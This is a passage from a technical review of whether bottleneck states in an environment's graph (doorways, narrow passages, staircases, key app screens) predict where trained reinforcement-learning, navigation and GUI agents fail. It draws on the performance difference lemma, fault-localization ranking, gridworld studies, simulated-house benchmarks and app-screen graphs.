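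Suppose the agent in the seven-state example goes from L1 through L3 to D, turns back to L3, and then goes through D and R1 to the goal. Its only mistake is turning back at D, which lowers the return from D by 0.171. Discounted for the two moves before it, the loss is 0.81 × 0.171 = 0.139. This matches the drop in the total return, from 0.729 to 0.590, because the reward arrives with the sixth move instead of the fourth.

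Averaging over all attempts that start in s₀ gives

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = Σₛ N(s) · Σₐ π(a|s) · [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)]

where V^π(s₀) is the trained policy's expected return and N(s) is the expected number of visits it makes to s. A visit after t moves counts as γᵗ. These counts form the row for s₀ in the successor representation, provided that the table describes the trained policy and not a random walk.

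The inner sum is the probability of a wrong action multiplied by the average loss from one. Each state's share of the lost return is therefore a product of three factors:

return lost at s = visits × error rate × cost of an error

The same decomposition works without discounting. For attempts of fixed length, *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) expresses the shortfall as the expected sum of the losses along the policy's own path. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a version of the lemma that uses undiscounted expected visits. If success earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the loss from an error is the drop in the probability of success.

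A structural score contains, at most, information about visits. The next table shows what happens when the policy starts in L1 and has the same 10% chance of picking a wrong move in every state. If a state has two wrong moves, the policy chooses between them at random.

| State | Discounted visits | Average cost of an error | Return lost | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.06 | 0.073 | 0.0077 | 15% |
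| L2 | 0.14 | 0.073 | 0.0010 | 2% |
| L3 | 1.05 | 0.154 | 0.0162 | 32% |
| D | 0.89 | 0.171 | 0.0152 | 30% |
| R1 | 0.72 | 0.145 | 0.0105 | 21% |
| R2 | 0.03 | 0.100 | 0.0003 | 1% |

D and its two neighbors, the three states with the highest betweenness, account for about 82% of the lost return. So the argument works well here if the agent has to cross the building and errs equally often everywhere. If retraining cut the error rate at D to 1%, D's share of the loss would fall to about a tenth of what it was, but its betweenness would stay at 18.

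### The routes that a task uses

Ordinary betweenness gives every pair of states the same weight. The example has 42 ordered pairs of different states, and D lies between 18 of them. An agent that always travels from L1 to R3 uses only one of those pairs, and its path passes through D. An agent that always travels from L1 to L2 never passes through D, so its error rate there could be 100% without affecting its performance, and D would still have the highest betweenness.

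Even on the way from L1 to R3, the agent doesn't visit D more often than the states around it, because a shortest path passes through L1, L3, D and R1 once each. Unlike those states, D is also on the route for many other starts and goals, so the second premise is most plausible for an agent that has to reach places all over the building. For an agent with a single task, a tester can estimate the visits directly by recording some runs. The recordings also show whether the policy takes the shortest path. If the building had a second, longer connection and the policy had learned to use it, the agent would not go through the door.

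### How much an error costs

In the two-room building, the worst move at D adds two steps, and it becomes fatal only when there is a trap off D. Research on imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert, calls this difference recoverability. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) describes it with a number μ that stays small if the expert could recover from any single wrong action. If recovery is impossible, μ can be as large as H, the number of steps in an attempt. For an agent that can ask the expert for corrections while it learns, the expected shortfall is at most about

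μH · log|Π| / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the agent could learn and n is the number of training attempts. Making the task ten times longer raises this limit tenfold if mistakes are recoverable, and up to a hundredfold if they aren't.

A single bad state can cause the larger loss. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) shows that an error rate of κ in one state can lead to a loss on the order of κT² when recovery takes up most of a T-step attempt. This is the product of the three factors, since there can be about T visits to the state, each with an error rate of κ, and each error can lead to a loss of about T. Keeping the loss on the order of κT would require an error rate of about κ/T in that state, which, according to the paper, can be hard to achieve in practice.

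Whether an error ruins an attempt does not depend on whether the state connects two regions. Some errors in narrow places do little harm. In the simulator used for *The One RING* (2024), which trains robots to move around indoors, a collision only wastes time. But *JUICER* (Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated robot arm to assemble furniture, and mistakes while inserting a part often made the arm drop it and fail the whole task.

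A high cost can also belong to a state that the agent seldom visits. The numbers in this table are invented:

| State | Attempts that reach it | Error rate | Effect of an error | Attempts that fail there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice in a side room | 20% | 5% | fatal | 1% |
| Doorway with a trap | 100% | 0.1% | fatal | 0.1% |
| Doorway without a trap | 100% | 10% | two extra steps | 0% |

The side room causes ten times as many failures as the doorway with the trap, even though the agent faces the side room's choice only a fifth as often. The gap is wider if a tester places the agent directly in each state, with one failure expected in 20 trials in the side room and one in 1,000 at the doorway with the trap. The doorway without a trap has the highest error rate of the three but never causes a failure. If the agent may turn back more than once, it loses about 0.22 steps per attempt there.

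### More visits also mean more practice

A policy that often passes through a doorway during testing usually did so during training too. *Discerning Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) points out that a standard method for learning values updates frequently visited states more than rare ones. In an experiment in *Deep Intrinsically Motivated Exploration in Continuous Control* (2022), an agent that always chose the action it rated highest kept seeing the same states, and learning steadily reduced the errors in its value estimates there. Practice should therefore lower the error rate at a bottleneck, which counts against the fourth premise.

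Whether this cancels the effect of frequent visits depends on how quickly errors decline. Suppose two states are equally difficult, the agent visits them in the same proportions in training and in testing, and the error rate falls as 1/nᵅ after n visits. The number of errors in testing is then proportional to

n × 1/nᵅ = n¹⁻ᵅ

If α is 1, the agent makes the same number of errors in every state, however often it goes there. It makes more errors in rarely visited states than in often-visited ones if α is above 1, and fewer if α is below 1. With α at 1, a side room that gets a fifth of the doorway's visits would have five times the doorway's error rate, or 0.5% in the invented example. The 5% in the table therefore needs a further explanation, such as a harder decision.

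Some measurements suggest that errors fall more slowly than that. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated robot arm on different numbers of demonstrations and fitted a curve of this kind to its failure rate. Across three tasks of varying difficulty, α ranged from 0.06 to 0.72. A state with a fifth of the visits would have about 64% as many errors as the busier one if α were 0.72, and about 27% as many if α were 0.19. These exponents describe whole tasks and numbers of demonstrations, so they may not hold for visits to single states. But they show that practice can lower the error rate at a doorway and still leave it with the most errors.

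### Swapping in a default action

Pouget and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether policies err where their decisions matter. They adapted fault localization, a technique that programmers use to find bugs. It compares passing and failing tests and ranks the parts of a program by how strongly running them is associated with failure. For a policy, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a default action, such as repeating the previous one, and a condition for passing, such as balancing a pole for 200 steps.
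2. Run the policy many times. In each run, select some of the states at random as the agent reaches them, and use the default action there instead of the policy's choice. If the agent returns to a state in the same run, treat it the same way again.
3. For each state, count the passing and failing runs with the policy's own choice and with the default.
4. Rank a state high if the default makes failure more likely there.

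For example, if 60 of 100 runs failed when the agent used the default in some state, compared with 20 of 100 when it followed the policy, that state would rank high. The researchers used 5,000 runs for each of the two simpler tasks and replaced the policy's choice in 20% of states in most tasks.

Nobody can compute the true ranking for a large task, so they tested their ranking indirectly with pruned policies, which follow the original policy in the top-ranked states and use the default everywhere else. If the ranking is good, a pruned policy should earn most of the reward with few of the original decisions. The table shows how much of the original policy an agent needed to earn 90% of the original reward when decisions were restored in order of rank or at random.

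| Task | States, by rank | States, at random | Steps, by rank | Steps, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The ranking clearly beats a random order in most of these tasks, but the two measures can give different results. In the Atari game StarGunner, the pruned policy uses the default in 60% of the known states, yet it follows the original policy in 99% of its steps because it rarely reaches the states where the default applies. In several other games, including Alien and Boxing, no ranking recovered 90% of the reward, partly because the agent kept reaching states that had not appeared in the test runs. The comparison also favors fault localization, because Pouget and colleagues calculated four versions of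 the score and reported the best one at each point.

The same difference explains why their baseline, which ranks states by number of visits, looked good when measured by states restored and much worse when measured by steps. If a tenth of the states take up 90% of the steps, restoring the original policy in that tenth means the agent follows it almost all the time, so the reward recovers whether or not the decisions in those states matter. A bottleneck score that mainly tracks visits could look good for the same reason.

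#### What the ranking leaves out

MiniGrid is the closest of these tasks to the two-room building. A wall with a single gap separates the agent from its goal, and both move between attempts. In Pouget and colleagues' example, scores were higher where the agent had to turn than where it walked straight ahead. The gap would therefore probably score low for an agent that walks straight through it, although every successful route uses it.

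That low score would depend on the default action. On a straight bridge, repeating the previous move is correct at every step, so using it as the default does no harm and all the states rank low, even though one step sideways is fatal. Pouget and colleagues repeated their experiments with random actions as the default. The results hardly changed in MiniGrid, but in CartPole the share of steps that needed the original policy rose from 22% to 61%.

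#### Strong and weak policies

The researchers compared a strong CartPole policy, which earned the maximum of 200, with a weak one, which earned 97 because they had stopped its training early. The two policies agreed in 80% of the top-ranked tenth of states, compared with about 64% of states overall. If the strong policy's choices are right, the weak one errs less often where decisions matter most than it does overall, contrary to the fourth premise.

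But in the tenth of states that the agent visited most, the policies disagreed greatly. This seems to contradict the idea that practice prevents errors, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers ranked the states using the strong policy, and a policy that drops the pole early may have spent its time in different states. Second, a different action may not be a mistake. The pole is usually near the center, where decisions had low scores, so pushing the cart either way may do little harm. Many disagreements in frequently visited states could therefore do less harm than a few in states where the pole is about to fall.

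#### Later versions of the method

McNamee and Chockler replaced the fault-localization score with their estimate of how much each choice improves on a random action. In 20 small gridworlds with lava, ranking by either measure allowed about the same amount of pruning.

Levin and Chockler (2024), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, argue that one decision seldom matters much by itself in a complex task, so they look for groups of states whose decisions matter together. In the Atari game Bowling, ranking states by how often they were visited did about as well as their best method, even when counted in steps. In Krull, it did poorly, and a ranking of groups did best. How well visit frequency substitutes for importance therefore depends on the task. A list of single bottlenecks would also miss a failure that requires two mistakes in different places.

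### Narrow passages demand precision

Defenders of the fourth premise can reply that the error rate depends on more than practice. Many bottlenecks are physically narrow, so an action that would be good enough in the middle of a room may make the agent hit the door frame. A navigation policy in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) often failed in narrow passages between obstacles, where its collisions were concentrated.

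Xu and colleagues measured how much extra demonstrations help a robot arm insert a peg into a hole at different clearances. With 10 mm of clearance, ten times as many demonstrations would cut the failure rate by about 81% (α = 0.72). With 4 mm, they would cut it by only about 35% (α = 0.19). If doorways behave similarly, an agent can practice going through a tight one in every attempt and still err there more than elsewhere.

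The difficulty also depended on the robot. Xu and colleagues estimated the clearance below which no number of demonstrations would be enough: 2.35 mm for the standard setup, 3.85 mm without the camera on the robot's wrist, and 1.27 mm with clearer demonstrations. By these estimates, which extend beyond the clearances they tested, the arm could learn a hole with 3 mm of clearance only if it had the wrist camera. A bare transition graph includes neither the camera nor the clearance, so a tester who expects precision to cause failures has to measure the clearance separately.

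In *JUICER*, the person who gave the demonstrations labeled states that required high precision as "bottlenecks," and the system generated extra training examples around them. This helped most in the two tasks where the main difficulty was inserting a part. In a third task, assembling a lamp, the main problem was grasping a bulb that could roll away, and adding 50 complete successful runs to the training data tripled the success rate. In the fourth, a table with a long series of subtasks, adding complete runs doubled the success rate. So even labels based on the need for precision didn't cover the main weakness in every task.

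A failure in a passage can also begin before the agent gets there. *Collision-Free Is Not Enough* (2026) studies a simulated robot whose learned stair-climbing policy can't turn on the stairs. The policy succeeded 98.7% of the time when the robot reached the stairs within 5° of the right heading, but only 32.7% of the time when it was off by more than 25°. Arriving up to 0.4 m to one side made little difference. The robot fell on the stairs, but often because of its heading on arrival. A tester who started every trial on the stairs with a perfect heading would see almost no failures.

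### Abrupt changes at a doorway

Another reply is that a camera's view can change almost completely during one step through a door, and the best action often changes too. A neural network tends to respond similarly to similar inputs, which helps in the middle of a room but can cause mistakes where a small difference in position requires a different move. Mesbah and colleagues' detector used this property to find doorways.

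The peg-insertion experiments suggest that policies can perform worse when it is unclear which action to take at a narrow opening. One scripted expert made two extra corrections at the entrance to the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time with 5 mm of clearance. The other inserted the peg directly and succeeded only about half the time. Xu and colleagues trained policies on each expert's successful attempts, and the policies trained on the less reliable expert could handle tighter holes. They attribute the difference to the extra corrections, which made it harder to tell from the observations which action should come next.

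But bottlenecks and abrupt changes can each occur without the other. In a T-shaped corridor, every position along the stem is a bottleneck because it connects the parts on either side of it. The agent can keep walking forward until it reaches the junction, where it first has to choose between left and right. A detector that uses only connections would therefore mark positions along the stem, where the agent has almost nothing to decide.

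### Failures behind the bottleneck

The last reply is that an agent gets little practice in a room if it seldom gets through the doorway. Kakade and Langford explain how this can slow learning. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy in the direction that raises its expected return, and each state influences the adjustment in proportion to how often the agent visits it. A rarely visited state therefore has almost no influence, even if the agent must learn the right action there to do well.

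They illustrate the problem with a two-state task. At first, the agent spends 20% of its time in the state it needs to learn about. As its behavior in the other state improves, it stays there longer, and that share drops as low as one in ten million. The agent's reward then stays flat for a very long time. Exploring at random may not help. In a chain of 50 states where two of the three actions lead backward, an agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the far end.

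Methods designed for exploration can have a milder version of the same problem. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) notes that agents trained to visit many states can still linger in some rooms of a building and neglect others, and that narrow connections between the rooms make this more likely.

On this account, the bottleneck helps cause failures, but they would occur in the next room, in states that may have low betweenness. A tester who starts the agent at the doorway and stops the trial once it is through would miss them. They would also stay hidden in ordinary runs as long as the agent seldom reached that room.

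A second form of the performance difference lemma shows this. It counts the optimal policy's visits and assumes the trained policy takes over after each action. *Dual Approximation Policy Optimization* (2024) gives both forms. Both give the same total shortfall, but they can divide it among the states completely differently.

Suppose a policy in the seven-state example always turns back at D and would also turn back at R1 if it got there. It never reaches the goal, so it loses the full 0.729. Counting the policy's own visits puts the entire loss at D, where it errs repeatedly. The other form puts the entire loss at R1, because a correct move there would raise the return from that state from 0 to 1. A correct move at D would gain nothing, since the agent would turn back one step later. A tester who watched ordinary runs would find only the error at D, and fixing it would expose the one at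 R1.

Kakade and Langford call this difference between the two sets of visits a mismatch. They address it by starting training attempts in many different states, so that the agent also practices where it seldom goes by itself. An agent trained this way might do no worse behind the door than elsewhere, even though the door's place in the graph would be the same.

Even a clear link between doorways and failure can therefore have several explanations. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) reports that one navigation agent's success rate was 34.8 percentage points lower on routes with more moves between rooms. The agent could be failing in the doorways or in the rooms behind them, or it could be failing more often because those routes are longer.

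## Failures measured in gridworlds and simulated houses

To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compute a bottleneck score for every state, record where a trained policy goes wrong, and compare the two among states with equal distances and equal numbers of visits. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Five differently worded searches of arXiv found no study that compared betweenness, graph cuts or eigenvectors of the successor representation with measured failures, though one could exist elsewhere.

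Some studies come close to testing whether bottlenecks predict failures. Wang and colleagues checked the bottlenecks from their centrality measure against maps of the mazes, not against a policy's failures. *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (2025) used betweenness centrality to guide the training of language-model agents on household tasks in a text simulation. The larger of its two models succeeded in 96.3% of tasks with betweenness and in 89.4% to 93.8% with three other centrality scores. This suggests that states with high betweenness are worth emphasizing in training, but the comparison doesn't show where the remaining failures occurred.

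### A graph of the policy's own moves

*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, but it predicts failures from a different graph than the one option discovery uses to find bottlenecks. Dash trained small neural networks to travel from any cell of a gridworld to any other, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. After 500 training attempts, Dash turned off random exploration and ran each policy from every start to every goal. The study covers five settings, with 20 separately trained policies in each.

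For a fixed goal, a trained agent always makes the same move from a given cell. Drawing only those moves gives a graph with exactly one arrow out of each cell. Following the arrows from any cell leads to the goal, a loop, or a cell where the agent stays because it keeps pushing against a wall. Dash calls these endpoints attractors, and the cells that lead to an attractor form its basin. Unlike the transition graph, this graph can differ between policies.

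The predictor, local goal support, looks only at the cells next to the goal g:

LGS(g) = (neighbors of g from which the policy steps onto g) / (all neighbors of g)

Stepping onto the goal is always the best move from a neighboring cell, so support equals one minus the policy's error rate over those cells. If support is 0, the agent can't reach the goal from anywhere else, because every route ends with a step from a neighboring cell. Positive support guarantees success only from the neighboring cells where the policy steps onto the goal.

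Dash counted a goal as a failure if the policy reached it from fewer than a quarter of the other cells, and predicted failure when support was 0.5 or less. In the table of results, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the last two columns are calculated from the counts Dash reports.

| Setting | Precision | Recall | F1 | Base rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open 8 × 8 grid | 0.921 | 0.929 | 0.925 | 0.52 | 1.8 |
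| Same grid, more training on edge goals | 0.834 | 0.933 | 0.881 | 0.49 | 1.7 |
| Same grid, learning from whole attempts | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.891 | 0.74 | 1.2 |
| Open 12 × 12 grid | 0.939 | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| 8 × 8 grid with walls and a narrow passage | 0.924 | 0.872 | 0.897 | 0.53 | 1.7 |

The rule works well in all five settings, but its precision is high partly because these policies failed at about half of all goals or more. In the 12 × 12 grid, a rule that flagged every goal would have a precision of 0.78. In the main setting, the rule's lift is 1.8, close to the maximum of 1.9.

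Support also ranks the goals of a single policy well. In the walled grid, when a goal where the policy failed was compared with one where it succeeded, the failed goal had less support about 96% of the time, counting ties as half. For the worst of the 20 policies, the figure was 89%.

This accuracy is partly built into the measure, because support checks the last step of the same routes that the success rate counts. Support also requires the trained policy, but a tester checks at most four cells per goal instead of running the policy from every other cell. It predicts which goals an agent will fail to reach, but gives little information about where on the way the agent goes wrong, unless the mistake happens right beside the goal.

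#### Differences that the layout can't explain

Dash didn't calculate betweenness or any other score of the environment, so the study can't show whether local support predicts failures better than a bottleneck detector would. In the open 8 × 8 grid, the 20 policies had the same layout, network design and training procedure, yet their success rates ranged from 26% to 67%. A bottleneck detector based on betweenness couldn't explain any of that variation, because betweenness is identical for all 20.

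A single policy reached the goal at (3,4) from every start but failed from most starts when the goal was (4,3). In an empty square grid, these cells are mirror images across the diagonal, so they have the same betweenness. The difference in failures must therefore come from the learned policy.

More practice at the difficult goals had little effect. Cells on the edge of the grid make up 44% of the goals, and Dash raised their share of the training attempts to 70%. Success at edge goals rose from 31% to 34%, while success at interior goals fell from 40% to 37%. Redistributing practice may therefore shift failures from some goals to others without preventing many of them, at least in policies trained this briefly.

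### What walls and a narrow passage changed

The walled grid has 52 free cells, and some routes must go through the narrow passage. Averaged over all policies and goals, agents succeeded about 31% of the time in the walled grid, compared with 44% in the open grid, even though Dash allowed them 24 moves in the walled grid and only 16 in the open one.

Dash sorted the graphs for each policy and goal into four regimes to describe how policies fail. One of the quantities involved is fragmentation, the probability that two randomly chosen starts lead to different attractors.

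| Regime | Definition | Open 8 × 8 | Walled 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-dominant | at least 75% of cells lead to the goal | 34.1% | 11.0% |
| Competitor-dominated | one wrong attractor captures at least half of the cells, and more than the goal does | 50.8% | 36.7% |
| Fragmented | fragmentation is at least 0.3, and neither the goal nor a single wrong attractor dominates | 9.4% | 49.3% |
| Partial | everything else | 5.8% | 3.0% |

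In the open grid, a policy that fails usually sends the agent to the same wrong place from most starting positions. With walls, the failures are more often spread over several places. Dash suggests that the walls split the grid into regions with separate routes.

The walls also weakened the link between support and complete success. When policies moved onto the goal from every neighboring cell, they reached it from 92% of starts in the open grid but only 63% in the walled one. Agents that started farther away often never arrived. Trouble with the passage could explain this, but walls also make routes longer and give agents more places to get stuck. Dash's maps show some agents pushing against walls and one goal near the passage with a low success rate, but the paper doesn't report how many failed runs needed to use the passage or where they ended.

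The definition of failure can even miss a policy that never gets through a doorway. In the seven-state example, suppose the policy moves correctly everywhere except at D, where it turns back to L3. Both neighbors of the goal R3 step onto it, so support is 1. The policy succeeds from R1 and R2, two of the six possible starts, and this 33% is above the cutoff of a quarter. Dash's rule would therefore predict no failure and count that prediction as correct, although an agent that starts in the left room never reaches the goal. The problem does show up in the four regimes, where the graph is competitor-dominated because the loop between L3 and D captures four of the seven states.

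Dash's procedure already records all the data needed for a direct test. For each cell, a researcher could count the goals for which the policy's move brings the agent no closer, then compare that count with the cell's betweenness and its distance from the goal. The result would apply to small networks with little training, and policies that succeed 95% of the time might fail in different places.

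### Room transitions in simulated houses

Evidence from more realistic environments comes mostly from object navigation, in which an agent has to find something such as a bed or a laptop in an unfamiliar house. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* looked for properties of these tasks that predict failure. It tested three agents in ProcTHOR, a simulator that generates houses automatically. DD-PPO had learned by reinforcement learning in ProcTHOR itself. Uni-NaVid had trained on HM3D, a collection of scanned buildings, and Gemini-3.8-flash is a general-purpose model that chose its moves from camera images. The method, called WEDGE, works as follows:

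1. Run the agent on many tasks, and record measurements of each house, target and route.
2. Show a language model 15 successes and 15 failures, and ask it for features that might explain the difference, written as short programs.
3. Calculate each feature for all tasks, and compare the success rates in the third with the lowest values and the third with the highest.
4. Keep the feature if the gap is at least 10 percentage points, is statistically significant and reappears in tasks set aside for checking.
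5. Discard the feature if it nearly duplicates one already kept or adds too little to a prediction of success.

| Agent | Feature | Gap in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | Share of the positions in the target's room from which the target is visible | 28.5 points |
| DD-PPO | Whether the target is visible from a doorway of its room (in rooms with low visibility) | 22.5 points |
| Uni-NaVid | Share of the shortest route covered before the target comes into view | 37.3 points |
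| Uni-NaVid | Number of moves between rooms on the shortest route | 34.8 points |
| Gemini | Share of the shortest route covered before the target comes into view | 37.6 points |

The number of moves between rooms is the feature closest to a bottleneck measure, since each move takes the agent through a connection. But longer routes may explain part of the gap measured for this feature, and the rooms' walls also hide the target for most of the way.

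Distance alone could make an agent fail more often on routes with more room transitions. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of short routes and 40% of long ones, no matter how many doorways it crosses. If 90% of the routes with the fewest room transitions are short, and 90% of those with the most are long, the agent succeeds on 76% of the first group and 44% of the second, a 32-point gap due entirely to distance.

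WEDGE partly controls for visibility. Both of Uni-NaVid's features survived the check for duplicates, and whichever entered later must have improved the prediction, so the number of room transitions isn't just another measure of how long the target stays hidden. But the procedure never compares routes of the same length, although it records every route's length.

Distance matters in similar tasks. *SOR-Nav* (2026) grouped single-floor searches by distance to the target. Success fell from 87.9% in the nearest group to 53.2% in the farthest in one set of scanned buildings, and from 92.4% to 36.8% in another. Whether a policy starts where it trained can matter as much, and a map of the building's connections doesn't show where that was. In a two-floor house in the *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), a policy succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts that began in the part of the house where it had trained,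 and in none of 20 that began at new places in the kitchen.

#### A score for each task, not for each state

All of WEDGE's features describe a whole task. If Uni-NaVid fails on a route through four rooms, these features have the same values whether the agent got stuck in the first doorway, searched the wrong room, or stood in front of the target without recognizing it. A tester could use the result to choose routes, such as ones through many rooms, but it gives no reason to place the agent in a doorway.

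The experiments also didn't test whether room transitions cause failures. WEDGE generates new training tasks around the feature with the largest gap, which for Uni-NaVid was the hidden part of the route. One round of this training raised the agent's success rate in ProcTHOR from 51.6% to 54.5%. Training on randomly chosen tasks lowered it to 46.6%, and training on tasks the agent had previously failed raised it to 53.1%. This is some evidence that hidden targets were a real weakness, but the experiment wasn't repeated with tasks generated around room transitions.

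#### Three agents, three lists

Only Uni-NaVid's list includes room transitions, although all three agents searched the same kind of house. A feature missing from a list may still have had an effect, since the language model may never have proposed it, or it may have added too little to the features already kept. Still, DD-PPO's largest weakness concerned what the agent could see after reaching the right room, while the largest weakness of the other two concerned the route there.

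An agent's weaknesses can also change while the houses stay the same. Gemini's largest weakness changed from the hidden part of the route to small target rooms in large houses after one round of adaptation, which in its case meant adding a single worked example to its instructions.

### Failures on the way to the stairs

A staircase connects two floors much as D connects two rooms. Several studies have counted failures on staircases, and they provide some of the best evidence of where failures occur, although none of them computed a bottleneck score.

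*PIRLNav* (2023) examined 592 failed searches by its best agent and labeled the causes by hand. In 21% of them, the target was on another floor and the agent failed to climb or descend the stairs. In another 20%, the agent saw the target but didn't go to it. In the largest category, 27%, the agent had found the right kind of object but the data lacked a label for it.

The paper suggests that the stairs caused so many failures because climbing is hard to learn and few training tasks require it. The stairs are an exception to the argument that agents get plenty of practice at bottlenecks, because a staircase has high betweenness even if most training targets are on the floor where the agent starts.

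Better evidence comes from changing how the agent handles the stairs. In *Learning Modular Policy for Multi-Floor Object Navigation*, Zhai, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a navigator from separate parts for recognizing objects, choosing a floor, exploring it and moving, so they could replace one part with an ideal version and see what improved. For the stairs, they moved the agent directly to the other floor and counted this as 20 steps. They concluded that the main weaknesses were recognizing objects and climbing stairs reliably, while the choice of floor was mostly sound. Six of the 26 failures they considered valid (23%) happened on the stairs, but with so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from 11% to 42%.

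The agent usually decided correctly whether to take the stairs but then had trouble carrying out that decision. Applying a measure such as the gap in action values to the choice of floor would therefore miss failures that happen after the choice is made.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Affordance-Conditioned Decision Making*, added a module for climbing stairs to six existing navigators. The module predicts where the agent should stand and which way it should face to enter or leave a staircase, and it was trained partly on its own mistakes and corrections to them. On two sets of routes between floors, average success rose from 16.4% to 27.7% and from 4.8% to 12.1%, so the navigators still failed on most routes. The average rate of failures at stair transitions fell from 34.2% to 23.8%. Yang and colleagues caution that the stairs did not necessarily cause the failures that occurred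 there.

#### Before the first step

Many stair failures begin before the agent reaches the stairs. The navigator in *LifelongCrossNav* (2026) uses one mode to find and approach a staircase and another to climb it. Of its failed searches for a single object on another floor, 28.0% ended in the approach mode and 3.5% in the climbing mode. When it had to find several objects in a row, the figures were 28.2% and 9.1%. The paper suggests that the navigator had an incomplete view of the stairs or a poor map of the ground near their entrance.

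A tester who placed the agent on the first step would therefore miss most of these failures. But the approach mode also includes the search for a staircase, which can take a long time. Many failures in that mode were timeouts or stalls, and an agent that spends most of its time searching will often still be searching when time runs out.

Longer routes also make agents more likely to run out of steps. *TravExplorer* (2026) compared failures across all its tasks with failures in tasks that required a change of floor. The share caused by reaching the step limit rose from 6% to 18%. The share caused by running out of places to explore, which the paper attributes partly to narrow stairs, rose from 2% to 7%. Mistaking another object for the target remained the largest source of failure, at 26%. The extra distance seems to have contributed at least as much to failure as the narrow stairs.

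Broad failure categories are hard to interpret. In *SOR-Nav*, tasks whose nearest target is on another floor account for 58.7% of the failures in one set of buildings and 51.3% in another. *SOR-Nav* notes that this label describes the task, not the cause of the failure. For example, an agent could fail such a task without seeing the stairs.

### Narrow passages and different agents

Some agents get stuck in narrow places, but the simulators cause part of the problem. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) tested a navigation agent in scanned buildings and manually sorted 217 errors that remained after other checks. In 60 of them, the agent was stuck in a narrow pathway. The researchers classified these as planning or navigation mesh errors. The mesh is the simulator's map of where an agent can walk, and real homes don't have one.

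*Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (2025) found a similar difference between simulation and the real world. In simulation, problems with planning or controlling movement were the most common cause of failure, at 29% of the causes listed, and narrow hallways were particularly difficult. The paper attributes no real-world failures to these problems. The robot's most common problem in the real world was misreading what it saw, such as mistaking a poster for a sign.

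The agent matters as well as the simulator. *LIVIN* (2026) contains digital copies of 30 furnished homes, in which a simulated humanoid robot follows directions along 45 routes. Three navigators controlled the same robot through the same walking software, and each tried every route three times.

| Navigator | Success rate | Failures from getting stuck | Failures from not stopping correctly at the goal | Failures from falling |
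|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.5% | 1.3% | 77.2% | 17.7% |
| OmniNav | 6.7% | 69.0% | 15.1% | 2.4% |
| DualVLN | 4.4% | 14.7% | 71.3% | 0% |

OmniNav sometimes repeated nearly the same motion against an obstacle without getting free. GPT-6 Astra got stuck in only one of its 79 failed runs and often stopped near the destination but not close enough. DualVLN also failed mostly at the end, but its failed runs finished an average of 6.2 m from the goal, compared with 3.2 m for GPT-6 Astra. A list of narrow passages might help someone test OmniNav, if those are where it gets stuck, but it would be little help with most of the other two navigators' failures.

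The researchers then let GPT-6 Astra switch to a second walking policy designed for cluttered spaces. In one home, the robot got through a narrow passage in the dining room that had stopped it before. But it often walked sideways with this policy, so its camera did not point where it was going. Across all routes, it succeeded in 47 of 135 runs, compared with 56 without the second policy. The difference could be chance, but there is no evidence here that better movement through tight spaces made the robot more successful overall.

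## Failures of language-model agents on a graph of screens or steps

Researchers can draw a gridworld's graph from its map, but an app has no such map, and the same page usually looks different from one visit to the next. A shop's product page, for example, shows a different item, picture and price. A useful graph therefore has to treat many different screenshots as one state.

### Building a graph of app screens

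Zhang and colleagues designed GUITAR, their framework for diagnosing failures in apps and websites, to treat two screens as one state if they allow the same task-relevant action at the same point in the workflow. For example, all pages where the user can buy the displayed item are one state. In a map app, the page for setting up directions and the page that shows the route look similar but are separate states because the user has to do different things there.

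The procedure starts from recorded runs:

1. Write a caption for each screenshot.
2. Use the captions, the actions and the goal to turn each run into a chain of general states, such as "product detail page."
3. Merge the chains into one graph, with an edge wherever one state followed another.
4. Relabel each chain with the graph's shared state names.
5. Assign every screenshot to one of these states.

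Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that reads images and text, carries out all five steps. For the main analysis, people then checked the assignments from the last step. They changed none for the CNN app and 25.3% for Maps.

Each state and each edge then gets a success rate:

C(s) = successful executions at s / visits to s

T(s,s′) = successful moves from s to s′ / attempts to make that move

The second rate separates mistakes that the first one combines. Two agents could have the same success rate for a page as a whole, even if one fails when it should stay on the page and fill in another field and the other fails when it should go on to the next page.

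Success here means getting a single step right, not completing a task. The graph comes only from successful runs, so it shows correct routes through the app and leaves out any page that an agent reaches only by a wrong tap, including any dead end.

### Where the failures were

Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents on three Android apps (Maps, Kitchen Stories and CNN) and three websites (Booking, Carmax and Kayak). The agents were Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 72B, OS-Atlas-7B, GUI-Owl-7B and 32B, Aguvis-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and UI-TARS-72B-DPO. On average, the 20% of states with the most failures accounted for 60.4% of all failures (95% interval 36.1% to 76.2%). The automatically built graphs for these tasks have 7 to 17 states, so a fifth of the states is about one to three kinds of screen.

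These states are bottlenecks only in the failure-based sense, so the 60.4% does not show whether agents fail at connecting states. Neither the paper nor its appendix compares failures with betweenness, degree (the number of edges at a state) or any other structural score.

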